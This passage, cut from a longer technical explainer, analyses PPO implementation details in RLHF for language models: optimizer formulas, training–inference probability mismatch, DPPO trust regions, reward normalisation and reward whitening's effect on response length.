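| Measure | OpenAI's TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch Adam | TensorFlow formula in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
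| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Approximate KL between old and new policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Mean change in log-probability | 0.0047 | 0.0081 | 0.0041 |
| Variance of that change | 0.00072 | 0.00467 | 0.00073 |

With PyTorch's Adam, clipping occurred about 4.4 times as often and the approximate KL was about six times as large. Changing only the formula removed nearly all of the gap, as the third column shows. The mean change in log-probability was 1.7 times as large, and that change affects the KL penalty of the next batch, so the discrepancy can compound.

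Over whole runs, the formula mattered mainly for GPT-2 XL, the largest model. Its KL and reward scores spiked early under PyTorch's Adam, most of all on the sentiment task, where the KL reached 17.5 in one seed, compared with the KL controller's target of 6. Huang and colleagues interpreted the spike as over-optimisation, but no outside judge evaluated the text.

The PPO settings listed in the 2024 replication include AdamW with $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ but not TensorFlow's Adam formula. Its larger models still produced good summaries, so a working RLHF run apparently doesn't need that formula, though matching OpenAI's old curves does.

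### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

In current systems, equal weights often give different probabilities even when the code is careful, which breaks an assumption behind the 2023 and 2024 details. A fast inference engine such as vLLM samples the responses, and a separate training program computes the gradients. The two add numbers in different orders and sometimes at different precision, so rounding gives different results.

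*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports log-probabilities from the training and inference programs for the same model. The average gap was small, but in some batches the worst token's log-probability differed by about 1.0, a factor of 2.7 in probability. A gap that large would put the token's probability ratio far outside PPO's clip range before any update.

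The same work introduces VeXact, a sampler that matches the trainer bit for bit, which isolates the effect of the mismatch. A 30-billion-parameter model was trained on maths problems with one update per batch and no clipping. With vLLM as the sampler, the training reward fell from 0.57 to 0.26 after step 280. With VeXact, it rose to 0.75, and accuracy on a held-out mathematics competition reached 53%, compared with 7% with vLLM.

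A program that uses the clip has to choose its denominator. It can recompute the old probabilities in the trainer, or take the ones the sampler reported. The choice is easier to see if the ratio is split in two, as in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

$$\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{new}}}{\pi^{\text{sampler}}_{\text{old}}}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{new}}}{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{update}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}{\pi^{\text{sampler}}_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{mismatch}}.$$

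Recomputing the old probabilities leaves only the update factor in the ratio. Every ratio then starts at 1, so the quick test passes even though the tokens came from a different distribution. In the VeXact experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reward under recomputation dropped from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps and later collapsed to nearly zero. The KL between the old and new policies looked normal during the early decline. With the sampler's probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there, while the run with matching sampler and trainer probabilities held at 0.93. These runs used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clip but replaces the value model with a comparison of several responses to the same prompt.

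Why a mismatch biases the update can be worked out at a single position. Let $p$ be the trainer's next-token distribution, $q$ the sampler's, $a$ a token's expected advantage and $s=\nabla_\theta\log p$ the direction that makes the token more likely. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, start from the decomposition

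$$\mathbb{E}_q[a\,s]=\mathbb{E}_q[a]\,\mathbb{E}_q[s]+\text{Cov}_q(a,s),\qquad \mathbb{E}_q[s]=-\nabla_\theta\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

If $q$ equals $p$, the average of $s$ is zero and only the covariance remains, the part that separates good tokens from bad ones. If they differ, the first term moves the trainer towards the sampler where the expected advantage is positive and away from it where the expected advantage is negative. The forgotten temperature is an example of this, because it makes $q$ sharper than $p$.

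Li and colleagues also distinguish rounding differences from stale weights, which arise when the sampler uses an older copy of the policy. On a small arithmetic task, a model trained with a matching sampler reached 46.5% accuracy. With a sampler rounded to 8 bits, uncorrected training reached 26.4%, and subtracting the average of $s$ under $q$ restored accuracy to 46.5%. With a stale sampler, the same correction reached only 12.2%, and adding weights of $p/q$, capped at 2, raised accuracy to 32.0%. A fix for one problem may not work for the other because rounding error stays roughly constant while staleness grows with every update.

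The sampler should return probabilities computed after applying temperature and any truncation of unlikely tokens. It should also pass on token IDs instead of text, because retokenizing the text can produce a different sequence.

### Limiting the change in probability instead of the ratio

Clipping even a correctly computed ratio may be a poor way to limit how much the policy changes. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. A token that goes from probability 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, far outside the clip range, though only about 0.01 of the probability has moved. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81, just inside the range, though 0.19 of the probability has moved to other tokens. Because vocabularies have many thousands of tokens, most of them rare at any given point, PPO restrains harmless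 changes and can let large ones pass.

Their alternative, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), limits how far the distribution moves. The simplest version looks only at the sampled token and requires

$$\big|\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big|\le\varepsilon,$$

which is the same as replacing PPO's range $1\pm\varepsilon$ with $1\pm\varepsilon/\pi_{\text{old}}$. With a limit of 0.1, the rare token could rise to about 0.10 and the common one could fall only to 0.89. Like PPO's clip, the limit blocks only moves away from the old policy. The old probability here is the sampler's own. When Qi, Zhou and colleagues switched to recomputed probabilities, a stable run collapsed.

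They also looked for the updates that make training unstable. Starting from a method with no clip, they blocked a token's update only if its advantage was negative and its probability had dropped by at least 0.5. These were at most 0.5% of updates, and blocking them was enough to keep training stable.

The BPCO study began its small maths test with the same replacement of PPO's clip by DPPO. With PPO's clip, the training reward rose and then collapsed. With DPPO it stayed stable, as Qi and colleagues report, so long as $\lambda$ was 1. At $\lambda=0.99$, where the value model's errors enter the advantages, training with DPPO became unstable too. DPPO limits the size of a policy change but cannot correct its direction. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises another objection, that DPPO applies the same threshold at every position in a response.

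### Where the reward comes in

The ratio and the KL term are computed only from token probabilities. The reward affects the policy update through the advantage, which multiplies whatever ratio the code has computed. Dropout or a wrong position number therefore corrupts the update in the same way whether the score comes from an answer checker or a model of human preferences, so these details need no separate test with a learned reward. The same reasoning applies to the mismatch between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities, although the experiments on it used rewards for correct answers.

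The DPPO paper contains a bound that makes the point formally. Let $J$ be the average reward, $L'$ the improvement estimated from the old policy's samples, $T$ the maximum length of a response, $\xi$ the largest absolute reward, and $D$ the largest distance between the two policies' next-token distributions (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). Then

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi_{\text{old}})\ge L'-2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D^2.$$

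The penalty on the right depends on the size of the reward, not on what the reward measures. It also depends heavily on response length through $T(T-1)$, which is 552 for the 24-token continuations used in 2019 and about 67 million for the 8,192-token limit in the small VeXact runs. The penalty is a worst case, but it suggests why short responses may tolerate errors that long ones do not.

Adam's $\varepsilon$ and the choice of clip set how far the policy moves per batch, and neither PyTorch's formula nor PPO's clip is a miscalculation. A learned reward matters indirectly here, because larger early steps take the policy sooner to the region where the reward model's errors are large. In the GPT-2 XL runs, KL and score rose sharply together, and we can't tell from the score alone whether the text improved.

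DPPO's results with a learned reward need the same caution. Qi and colleagues trained two chat models, of 9 and 4 billion parameters, against an 8-billion-parameter reward model. DPPO raised the reward model's score faster and further than GRPO, but that score is only a proxy for response quality. They also tested the smaller model on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges responses against a baseline's, and it won 80.9% of comparisons after a correction for length, so the higher score did not come from broken text. To learn whether one update rule gives better responses than another, though, an outside judge would have to compare policies that have drifted equally far from the reference model. After equal numbers of steps, the policy trained with the faster rule has also had more opportunity to exploit the reward model.

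## Setting the zero point and scale of the reward

The comparison loss leaves a reward model's zero point free and fixes its scale only loosely, so most RLHF programs transform the score before PPO uses it. The general form is

$$\tilde r(x,y)=\frac{r(x,y)-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are usually the mean and standard deviation of the scores on some set of responses. Programs differ in which responses they use, whether they both shift and divide, and whether $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stay fixed while PPO runs. None of this changes which of two responses scores higher. It does change how strong the KL penalty is, and sometimes it changes which behaviour PPO rewards.

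This step applies to the single score for the whole response. Whitening is a separate operation that rescales the per-token rewards of each batch after the program has added the KL terms.

### Where the mean and deviation come from

OpenAI's 2019 program keeps two extra numbers with the reward model, a gain $g$ and a bias $b$, and uses $g\,r+b$ as the score. To set them, it starts with $g=1$ and $b=0$, samples continuations of prompts from the starting language model, scores them, and computes their mean $\mu_D$ and standard deviation $\sigma_D$. The target is a mean of 0 and a deviation of 1, which gives the formulas that Huang and colleagues list in the 2023 replication:

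$$g=\frac{1}{\sigma_D},\qquad b=-g\,\mu_D.$$

For example, if the raw scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the gain is 0.5 and the bias is −1.5, so a raw score of 5 becomes 1.

The program normalises the reward model's scores twice. It does so before training because the final layer is still random and its outputs have an arbitrary scale, and again after training because training changes the scores' mean and spread. The second normalisation preserves the ranking of responses but changes the preference probabilities that the scores imply. For example, a raw gap of 2 implies an 88% chance that a labeller would prefer the better response, but after the scores are divided by 2, the same formula gives 73%. PPO never computes these probabilities, so the change is harmless unless someone reads the gap between normalised scores as log odds.

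Ziegler and colleagues normalised the score to keep its scale consistent across training. This was most useful in their online experiments, which retrained the reward model 19 times during a PPO run, each time starting with a new random final layer. Without normalisation, the zero point and scale could have jumped at every retraining. The samples for $\mu_D$ and $\sigma_D$ always came from the frozen starting model. If they had come from the current policy, each retraining would have reset the policy's average score to 0, and the scores could no longer have been used to tell whether the policy was improving.

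Some later programs also estimate the two constants with the initial policy and hold them fixed during PPO. The constants are then part of the trained system and may be needed after training. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) used PPO's value model to guide a search over possible continuations as the trained policy generates text. The search combines value predictions, which are in normalised units, with scores from the reward model. If nobody saved $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the two can't be combined, and Liu and colleagues have to replace the final score with the value model's estimate of it.

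The summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues shifts the reward model's scores but keeps the scale that reward-model training produced. In the 2024 replication, Huang and colleagues ran the trained reward model over the human-written summaries in the fine-tuning data and used the average score to set the bias of the final layer, so that these summaries average 0. A positive score then means that the reward model rates a response above the average human reference.

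Shifting every reward by the same constant sets only the overall average, while the comparison loss leaves a separate constant free for each prompt. Huang and colleagues report scores from a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model for two Reddit posts, whose human references scored −1.66 and 1.34. The gap may partly reflect a real difference in quality and partly a difference between prompts that the comparisons never constrained. The value model can learn the difference between prompts because it also reads the prompt.

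In PPO-max, Zheng and colleagues took the mean and deviation from the record of scores so far in the run, and also clipped the result:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\mu_{\text{hist}}}{\sigma_{\text{hist}}},\,-\delta,\,\delta\right).$$

Normalizing rewards with running statistics needs no separate sampling step, but the unit of reward changes during training. Suppose scores average 0 over the first half of a run and 2 over the second, with a standard deviation of 1 in each half. Over the whole run, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, because it reflects the rise in the average score as well as the spread among responses. An improvement of one raw point therefore adds 1 to the normalized reward at the start but only 0.71 at the end.

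Code for games and robots usually divides without shifting, and it divides by the spread of a running total. The standard PPO implementation that Engstrom and colleagues studied keeps a discounted sum of past rewards and divides each new reward by the sum's standard deviation so far:

$$G_t=\gamma G_{t-1}+R_t,\qquad \tilde R_t=\frac{R_t}{\text{std}(G_1,\dots,G_t)}.$$

A robot receives a reward at every step, and the value network has to predict the total, so it is natural to divide rewards by the spread of that total. It also makes sense not to subtract the mean, because subtracting a constant from every step's reward would penalise long episodes relative to short ones, and a robot rewarded for staying upright might then do better by falling over. A reward model scores each response once, whatever its length, so shifting the scores by a constant favours neither long nor short responses. Because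 each response has only one score, dividing by the spread of the total also amounts to dividing by the spread of the scores, which is how Zheng and colleagues wrote the method for language models.

### Dividing the score strengthens or weakens the KL penalty

Doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$, and the effect of normalisation follows in the same way. If a program normalises the score and then subtracts the penalty with coefficient $\beta$, the policy maximises

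$$\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(r-\mu-\beta\sigma\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right).$$

Dividing the score by its deviation while leaving $\beta$ alone therefore multiplies the effective KL penalty by that deviation, from $\beta$ to $\beta\sigma$.

In the 2024 replication, Huang and colleagues shifted the reward models' scores but did not divide them, so their $\beta$ of 0.05 applied to raw units. If they had also divided the scores, the same $\beta$ would have acted as follows.

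| Reward model | Average score, ± spread across 4 seeds | Deviation of scores, ± spread across 4 seeds | Effective β after division | KL that one raw point pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.11 ± 0.94 | 1.66 ± 0.09 | 0.083 | 12.1 |
| 2.8B | 0.93 ± 2.39 | 1.36 ± 0.21 | 0.068 | 14.7 |
| 6.9B | 4.78 ± 1.55 | 1.91 ± 0.08 | 0.096 | 10.5 |

Without division, one extra point of raw score offsets 20 nats of KL (the unit for KL computed with natural logarithms). With division, it offsets about half as much for the largest model. Someone who adds normalisation to this program has to lower $\beta$ to 0.037 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model and 0.026 for the 6.9-billion-parameter one to keep the old balance. Otherwise the policy will drift less from the reference model, and they could easily attribute the added stability to normalisation when a larger $\beta$ would have produced it just as well.

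It isn't obvious whether raw or normalised scores make the penalty more comparable between reward models. In raw units, a gap of 1 between two responses always means a predicted preference of 73% for the higher-scoring one. If these predictions were well calibrated, a wider spread of scores would mean that the reward model was better at predicting which responses people prefer, and dividing by the spread would make the penalty relatively stronger for the more accurate model. The replication's scores don't match this well, because the 1-billion-parameter reward model was the least accurate of the three sizes, yet its scores spread more widely than those of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Some of the scale is an accident of training, which is a reason to divide it out, at least when comparing runs across seeds or model sizes with the same $\beta$.

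Ziegler and colleagues found that, even after normalisation, runs with the same $\beta$ but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. For some experiments they therefore fixed a target KL and adjusted $\beta$ automatically by up to 2% per iteration. Such a controller also corrects for the scale of the reward. Compensating for a deviation of 1.4 takes about 17 iterations at the maximum rate, out of nearly 2,000 in a run on the style tasks, so dividing the reward by its deviation mostly affects the start of training.

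With running statistics, the effective penalty changes even though $\beta$ is constant. In the example above, where the historical deviation grew from 1 to 1.41, the effective penalty grew by 41% because scores had risen. This applies to PPO-max, which normalises the reward before adding the KL penalty. A program that added the KL penalty first and then divided the sum would scale the reward and the penalty by the same number, so their balance would not change.

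### When the zero point cancels

Adding a constant $c$ to every score should not change what the policy learns. The expected contribution of the constant to the policy gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[c\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=c\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=c\,\nabla 1=0,$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. In a finite batch the constant still adds noise, and a large one adds a lot. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the usual reward for the prompt, removes that noise. GRPO's baseline is the average of several responses to the same prompt, so the constant disappears at once. PPO's baseline is the value model, and there the constant disappears only if the value predictions contain it too.

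Whether the value model's predictions shift with the reward at the start of training depends on its initial weights. Huang and colleagues note that in OpenAI's 2019 code, the value model's final layer starts with all weights at zero, so its first prediction is 0 at every token. That prediction was right on average because normalisation had already given the starting model's samples an average score of 0. The summarisation work starts the value model from the reward model. If the copy includes the bias, a shift changes the score and all the predictions by the same amount, so every prediction error in GAE stays the same.

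A value model that hasn't learned the offset distorts the update unevenly along the response. For a 53-token summary with $\lambda=0.95$ and scores 2 lower than the value model expects, the error lowers the last token's advantage by the full 2. The effect shrinks by 5% with each step back towards the start, so the first token's advantage falls by only 0.14. Subtracting the average advantage afterwards still leaves the first token's advantage about 0.6 too high and the last token's about 1.3 too low. The last token of a finished summary is the EOS token, so until the value model learns the offset, PPO discourages the policy from ending its responses, for a reason unrelated to human preferences.

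The zero point does matter when the code combines the score with a fixed number, such as the −1 for a response without an EOS token. Going by the table, a 2.8-billion-parameter reward model one standard deviation below the mean across seeds would give an average score of about −1.5. Without a shift, a response with no EOS token would then score higher than the average finished summary. Huang and colleagues don't say whether they measured the averages in the table before or after the shift, but averages so far from 0 suggest before.

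The shift prevents this on average, though not for every response. For the two posts mentioned earlier, a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model wrote summaries that scored −3.42 and −3.99. Both summaries ended properly, but they would have received a higher reward from the fixed penalty if they had not.

Clipping rewards at fixed limits raises the same problem. The PPO code that Engstrom and colleagues examined usually clips rewards to between −5 and 5 or between −10 and 10. The largest reward models have raw scores with a mean of 4.78 and a standard deviation of 1.91. If those scores follow a bell curve, about 45% of them lie above 5, and the narrower range gives all of those responses the same reward. If the scores are first shifted to a mean of 0, the same limits affect less than 1% of them.

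### What the experiments found

The strongest evidence that reward scaling matters comes from simulated robots. Engstrom and colleagues trained agents on two walking tasks with all 16 combinations of four of PPO's code-level changes: reward scaling, clipping of the value loss, a special weight initialisation and a falling learning rate. For each combination they searched for the best learning rate and then compared five seeds at that rate. Agents reached the highest rewards only with reward scaling on, and the same was true of the initialisation and the falling learning rate. Because each combination had its own tuned learning rate, scaling did more than make up for a badly chosen one.

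Zheng and colleagues got a different result with language models and a learned reward. Their training curves looked much the same with and without reward scaling, and scaling did not prevent the policy from collapsing into repetitive patterns that the reward model scored too highly.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. The robot's value network starts from random weights and has to learn totals that build up over many steps, so the size of the rewards strongly affects how well it learns. Zheng and colleagues started their value model from the reward model, whose outputs were already in the right units. They also seem to have run the scaling comparison without a KL penalty, since they introduced the penalty in the next set of experiments and contrasted the results. If so, scaling the reward could not change its balance with a penalty. Dividing by a slowly changing number multiplied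 all the rewards by roughly the same factor, and Adam mostly cancels such a factor because it adjusts each step to the recent size of the gradient. The lack of a difference in these runs is therefore weak evidence about a run with a fixed $\beta$, where scaling the reward necessarily changes the effective penalty.

Normalising and clipping had more effect. With a limit of $\delta=0.3$, training stayed stable for a time, but response length, KL and perplexity kept drifting as they had before the plain runs collapsed. Zheng and colleagues concluded that longer training would probably lead to the same collapse. Runs with wider limits changed the policy more and reached higher rewards in the second half of training, but they warn that the higher rewards did not mean better responses by human judgement. They recommend combining a loose clip with other constraints on the policy, mainly the KL penalty.

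A clipping limit of 0.3 is much tighter than the limits in robotics code. If normalised scores follow a bell curve, about 76% of them lie outside ±0.3, so most responses get a reward of either -0.3 or 0.3. A summary two standard deviations above the mean gets the same reward as one 0.3 standard deviations above it. Changing $\beta$ can compensate for dividing the reward by a constant, but it can't restore the distinctions that clipping removes. Removing some of those distinctions may help when the reward is learned, because extreme scores may be the reward model's mistakes.

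Earlier work offered little evidence on reward clipping for the language-model work to confirm or contradict. Zheng and colleagues cite Engstrom and colleagues for the view that reward clipping is ineffective or even harmful in traditional reinforcement learning. But Engstrom's team lacked the computing power to include every item on their list in the full ablation, and reward clipping was among those they left out.

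These tricks can also fail when combined, even if they work individually. When Zheng and colleagues applied several at once, changes to the advantages conflicted with changes to the value loss. Two combinations converged: reward scaling with a clipped value loss, and normalising and clipping both the reward and the advantages. The researchers advise against mixing the methods further.

### Why a checked answer needs no normalisation

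When a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the zero point and scale are known in advance rather than estimated. The average reward is the share of correct answers, and the value model learns to predict the probability of success. A programmer could choose 1 and −1 instead, which would double the gap between correct and wrong answers and halve the KL penalty relative to the reward, but that choice is explicit and made only once.

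The fixed range also limits how far a KL penalty lets the policy drift. The best policy under the penalised reward must do at least as well as the reference model, which pays no penalty, and therefore

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r]}{\beta}\le\frac{1}{\beta}.$$

At $\beta=0.05$, the best policy can drift at most 20 nats from the reference model, or 8 if the reference model already gets 60% of the answers right. Any reward between 0 and 1 limits drift in the same way. Liu and colleagues trained a policy to avoid toxic text with $\beta$ fixed at 0.15, using scores from the classifier Perspective API that ran from 0 for toxic text to 1 for harmless text. The limit there is 6.7 nats. A reward model sets no such limit, because PPO may always find a response with a higher score. Clipping the scores to between −0.3 and 0.3 limits the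 drift to 12 nats at $\beta=0.05$.

Normalising a 0/1 reward with running statistics can make training worse by weakening the KL penalty relative to the reward. If a share $p$ of recent answers is correct, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 at 50% correct, 0.22 at 95% and 0.10 at 99%. Dividing by it multiplies the reward by 2, 4.6 and 10 respectively, while the KL penalty stays the same size. Between 50% and 99% correct, the effective penalty therefore falls to a fifth of its earlier strength, just as the policy runs out of problems it can learn from.

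## Whitening the per-token rewards

After the code has added the score to the last token's KL term, some PPO programs rescale all the token rewards once more before they compute advantages. This step, called reward whitening, comes from OpenAI's 2019 program. If the token rewards in a batch have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the program replaces each reward $R_t$ with

$$R'_t=\frac{R_t-m}{s}+m.$$

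Both statistics include every token of every response, so $s$ mostly reflects the difference between the few tokens that have a score and the many that don't. Huang and colleagues show one summary from the 2024 replication in which the last token's reward is 4.50 and the other tokens' rewards are only KL terms. With their $\beta$ of 0.05, a token's KL penalty is only 0.05 when its log-probability is 1 higher than under the reference model.

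The whitening function is easy to reimplement wrongly. According to the text of both replications, setting its `shift_mean` flag to True adds the mean back, but in the printed code False does that. OpenAI's program sets the flag to False for rewards, which restores their mean, and to True for advantages. The variance calculation also differs between libraries. As Huang and colleagues noted in 2023, TensorFlow divides the sum of the squared deviations by their number $n$, while PyTorch divides it by $n-1$ by default. In their example of nine rewards between 1.2 and 2.0, the smallest whitened reward is 0.05 in TensorFlow and 0.14 in PyTorch. The difference is negligible with thousands of tokens in a batch.

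### How whitening changes the reward for length

Rearranging the formula gives

$$R'_t=\frac{R_t}{s}+c,\qquad c=m\Big(1-\frac{1}{s}\Big).$$

Whitening therefore divides every reward by $s$ and then adds the same constant $c$ to every token. The division leaves the balance between the score and the KL penalty alone, because it applies to both. It also has little effect on the policy update if the program whitens the advantages later, since that removes any common factor. The constant is different. Over a response of $T$ tokens, the total reward becomes

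$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}R'_t=\frac{1}{s}\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t+cT,$$

and the last term depends on how long the response is.

Whitening did no harm in the 2019 style tasks, because every response had 24 tokens. The sampler kept going after an EOS token. Although the reward model received text cut off at a full stop, the program kept all 24 token rewards and put the score on the last one. Every response therefore gained the same $24c$, and the value model could learn how much of it remained at each position. The main 2019 tasks used a learned reward, but the fixed length would have made whitening harmless with any source of reward.

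Suppose a batch has two responses, of 40 and 60 tokens, that both score 4.5, and ignore the KL terms. The 100 token rewards add up to 9, so $m=0.09$. Their variance is $2\times4.5^2/100-0.09^2=0.3969$, so $s=0.63$ and $c\approx-0.053$. Dividing by $s$ turns each score into 7.14. Adding $c$ to every token then takes 2.11 from the shorter response and 3.17 from the longer one, leaving totals of about 5.03 and 3.97. Whitening therefore puts the shorter response ahead by more than a point, although the reward model gave both the same score.

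The direction depends on the signs of $m$ and $1-1/s$, as the same two lengths show with other scores.

| Score of both responses | $m$ | $s$ | $c$ | Whitened total, 40 tokens | Whitened total, 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.09 | 0.63 | −0.053 | 5.03 | 3.97 |
| −4.5 | −0.09 | 0.63 | 0.053 | −5.03 | −3.97 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 0.057 | 9.43 | 10.57 |

The longer response does better when scores are negative. It also does better when scores are very high, because $s$ is then above 1. If the KL terms are small, $s$ stays below 1 as long as typical scores have a magnitude below the square root of the average response length, or about 7 for 50-token responses.

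Adding the mean back reduces the length effect but doesn't remove it. Without this step, which someone following the text instead of the code might omit, the constant would be $-m/s$, or −0.143 in the first example. The totals would be 1.43 for the shorter response and −1.43 for the longer one. If the rewards only need rescaling, the code can divide them by $s$ without subtracting the mean, as code for robots usually does, and length then has no effect.

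A good value model can't absorb the constant in this case, because it can predict only the expected number of remaining tokens, and the actual number depends on which tokens the policy samples. Suppose the two responses have the same score and share their first 39 tokens, and at the 40th the policy is equally likely to end or to write a token followed by 20 more. In whitened units, ending has a value of 7.09 and continuing has a value of 6.03. A perfect value model predicts the average, 6.56, so the EOS token gets an advantage of 0.53 and the token that continues the response gets −0.53. Without whitening, both advantages would be zero. A more accurate value model assigns the length effect more precisely to the choice between stopping and continuing.

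The effect is easier to compare with the KL penalty in the reward's original units. Multiplying the whitened total by $s$ gives the original total plus $m(s-1)$ per token, which is −0.033 in the first example, so the 20 extra tokens lower the score by 0.67 points. The ideal policy weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.05, and if $m$ and $s$ stayed fixed, that reduction would make the longer response about 600,000 times less likely relative to the shorter one. PPO runs usually stop far short of the ideal policy, and $m$ and $s$ change as the policy does, but the calculation shows that a few hundredths of a point per token can matter.

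### The zero point matters again

A constant added to every response's score normally cancels once the value model has learned it. It doesn't cancel when rewards are whitened and response lengths vary, because it changes $m$, which determines the length effect. The comparison loss doesn't fix the zero point of the scores, so even if two reward models rank every pair of responses identically, one can push the policy toward longer responses and the other toward shorter ones.

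$m$ is the sum of all scores and KL terms divided by the number of tokens, so it has the same sign as the average penalised reward. That sign can change during a run. In the 2024 replication, the 1-billion-parameter model's summaries of two posts scored −3.42 and −3.99 before PPO, and 2.87 and 1.33 after. If those posts are typical, $m$ would start below zero and end above it, so whitening would favour longer summaries at first and shorter ones later. The 2019 normalisation gave the starting model's samples an average score of 0, so in a program that normalised scores this way and had responses of varying length, $m$ and the length effect would both start near zero.

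A reward from an answer checker has the same problem once lengths vary, but the programmer can see where zero falls on its scale. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, half the answers are correct, and the average response has 1,000 tokens. Then $m=0.0005$ and $s\approx0.022$, and in the original units whitening subtracts about 0.00049 from each token's reward. A correct answer of 2,200 tokens then totals −0.075, lower than the −0.049 for a wrong answer of 100 tokens. With rewards of 1 and −1 instead, $m$ is zero at the same accuracy, and the length effect disappears until the policy improves. As the average response gets longer, $s$ approaches 0, and the total subtracted from a response of average length rises to almost the whole average reward.

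### Padding can remove the effect or leave it in

Responses of different lengths need padding to fit in one array, so the whitened rewards depend on how the code handles the padded positions. The whitening function that Huang and colleagues print has no mask, so it averages over every number it receives. Their sampler always draws 53 tokens and then replaces everything after the first EOS token with padding, but they don't say whether those positions enter the mean and variance.

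If the code pads the shorter response in the two-response example to 60 tokens with zero rewards and includes the padding in the statistics, the mean falls to 0.075, the standard deviation falls to 0.576, and $c$ becomes −0.055. If the code then ignores the padded positions, the shorter response still comes out ahead, by 1.10 instead of 1.06. If it leaves $c$ in those positions and adds them into the returns, both responses receive $60c$ and the length effect disappears. Including the padded positions in the returns is usually a bug, since it rewards the policy for tokens outside the response, but it happens to recreate the equal response lengths used in 2019.

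Version 0.8.3 of TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models with reinforcement learning, passed a mask to the whitening function so that padding did not affect the mean or variance. This is correct, but it does not reduce the length effect.

### The summarisation ablation

Huang and colleagues trained their summarisation models with and without reward whitening. With whitening, the summaries were shorter, and GPT-3.5 preferred them to the human-written references less often. To control for length, they plotted the win rate against the logarithm of the ratio of summary length to reference length. The two versions performed about equally well at similar relative lengths. The main length-controlled plot covers only one seed of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, so a modest difference in quality could go unnoticed.

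They don't explain why whitening shortened the summaries. The constant $c$ may be the cause, but their experiment did not isolate it. It has the right sign to shorten summaries if the average penalised reward was positive for most of the run and $s$ was below 1, which fits the scores they show for trained policies. This explanation also requires that the returns did not include $c$ from padded positions.

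The evidence favours an effect of whitening on length over a general slowdown in training, though it comes from only one seed. A slowdown could also explain the shorter summaries and lower win rate, because PPO made summaries longer than the fine-tuned model's, and a policy that had moved less from its starting point would write shorter ones and win less often. But PPO also beat the fine-tuned model at every length, so a policy that had learned less should have done worse at equal length too, and the whitened one apparently didn't.

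Two further runs could test this explanation more directly. Dividing by $s$ without adding $c$ should bring the longer summaries back. Subtracting a large enough constant from every score to keep $m$ negative should make whitening lengthen the summaries, provided $s$ stays below 1. If neither change affected length, there would have to be another cause, such as the larger targets that whitening gives the value model.

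It's also unclear whether whitening made the summaries worse, because GPT-3.5's general preference for longer summaries may be a bias. If so, whitening may not have reduced quality, but if the extra length was useful, whitening removed something people would have wanted. Comparing summaries of equal relative length can't settle this, because it removes the length difference that whitening produced. The two policies may also write summaries of a given length for different posts.

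Researchers could easily miss the change in length if they judge an experiment by its reward, because the policy trains on the whitened total, while they usually plot the reward model's score or the penalised reward before whitening. If the reward model gave 40-token and 60-token summaries the same score, the plotted score would stay flat while the summaries shrank. Plotting response length as well would reveal the change, but judging the text is the only way to tell whether it is an improvement. The reward model may also favour longer or shorter responses, and the constant can offset or reinforce that bias.

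### Value predictions in whitened units

Whitening also makes the value model harder to use after training. Liu and colleagues wanted to combine its predictions with raw KL terms in their search over continuations, but the value model had learned to predict whitened rewards. The scale of those rewards depends on each batch's $s$, which is unknown at generation time. Knowing $s$ would still not be enough to convert the predictions back, because the constant adds an offset that depends on the number of remaining tokens.

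The predictions can also be much larger than the original scores. If scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and responses have 256 tokens, $s$ is about 1/16, so whitening multiplies every score by about 16. Liu and colleagues found predictions in the tens and traced them to implementation choices of this kind. These large values suppressed exploration in their search until they changed how the search started.

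They turned whitening off when training the sentiment and toxicity models, whose rewards came from fixed classifiers, but kept it on for the helpful and harmless chatbot, whose reward model was trained on human comparisons. For the chatbot, they had to leave the KL terms out of the search, which they warn raises the risk of exploiting the reward. The tasks and base models differ too much for these runs to show how whitening affected the responses.

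### Current defaults

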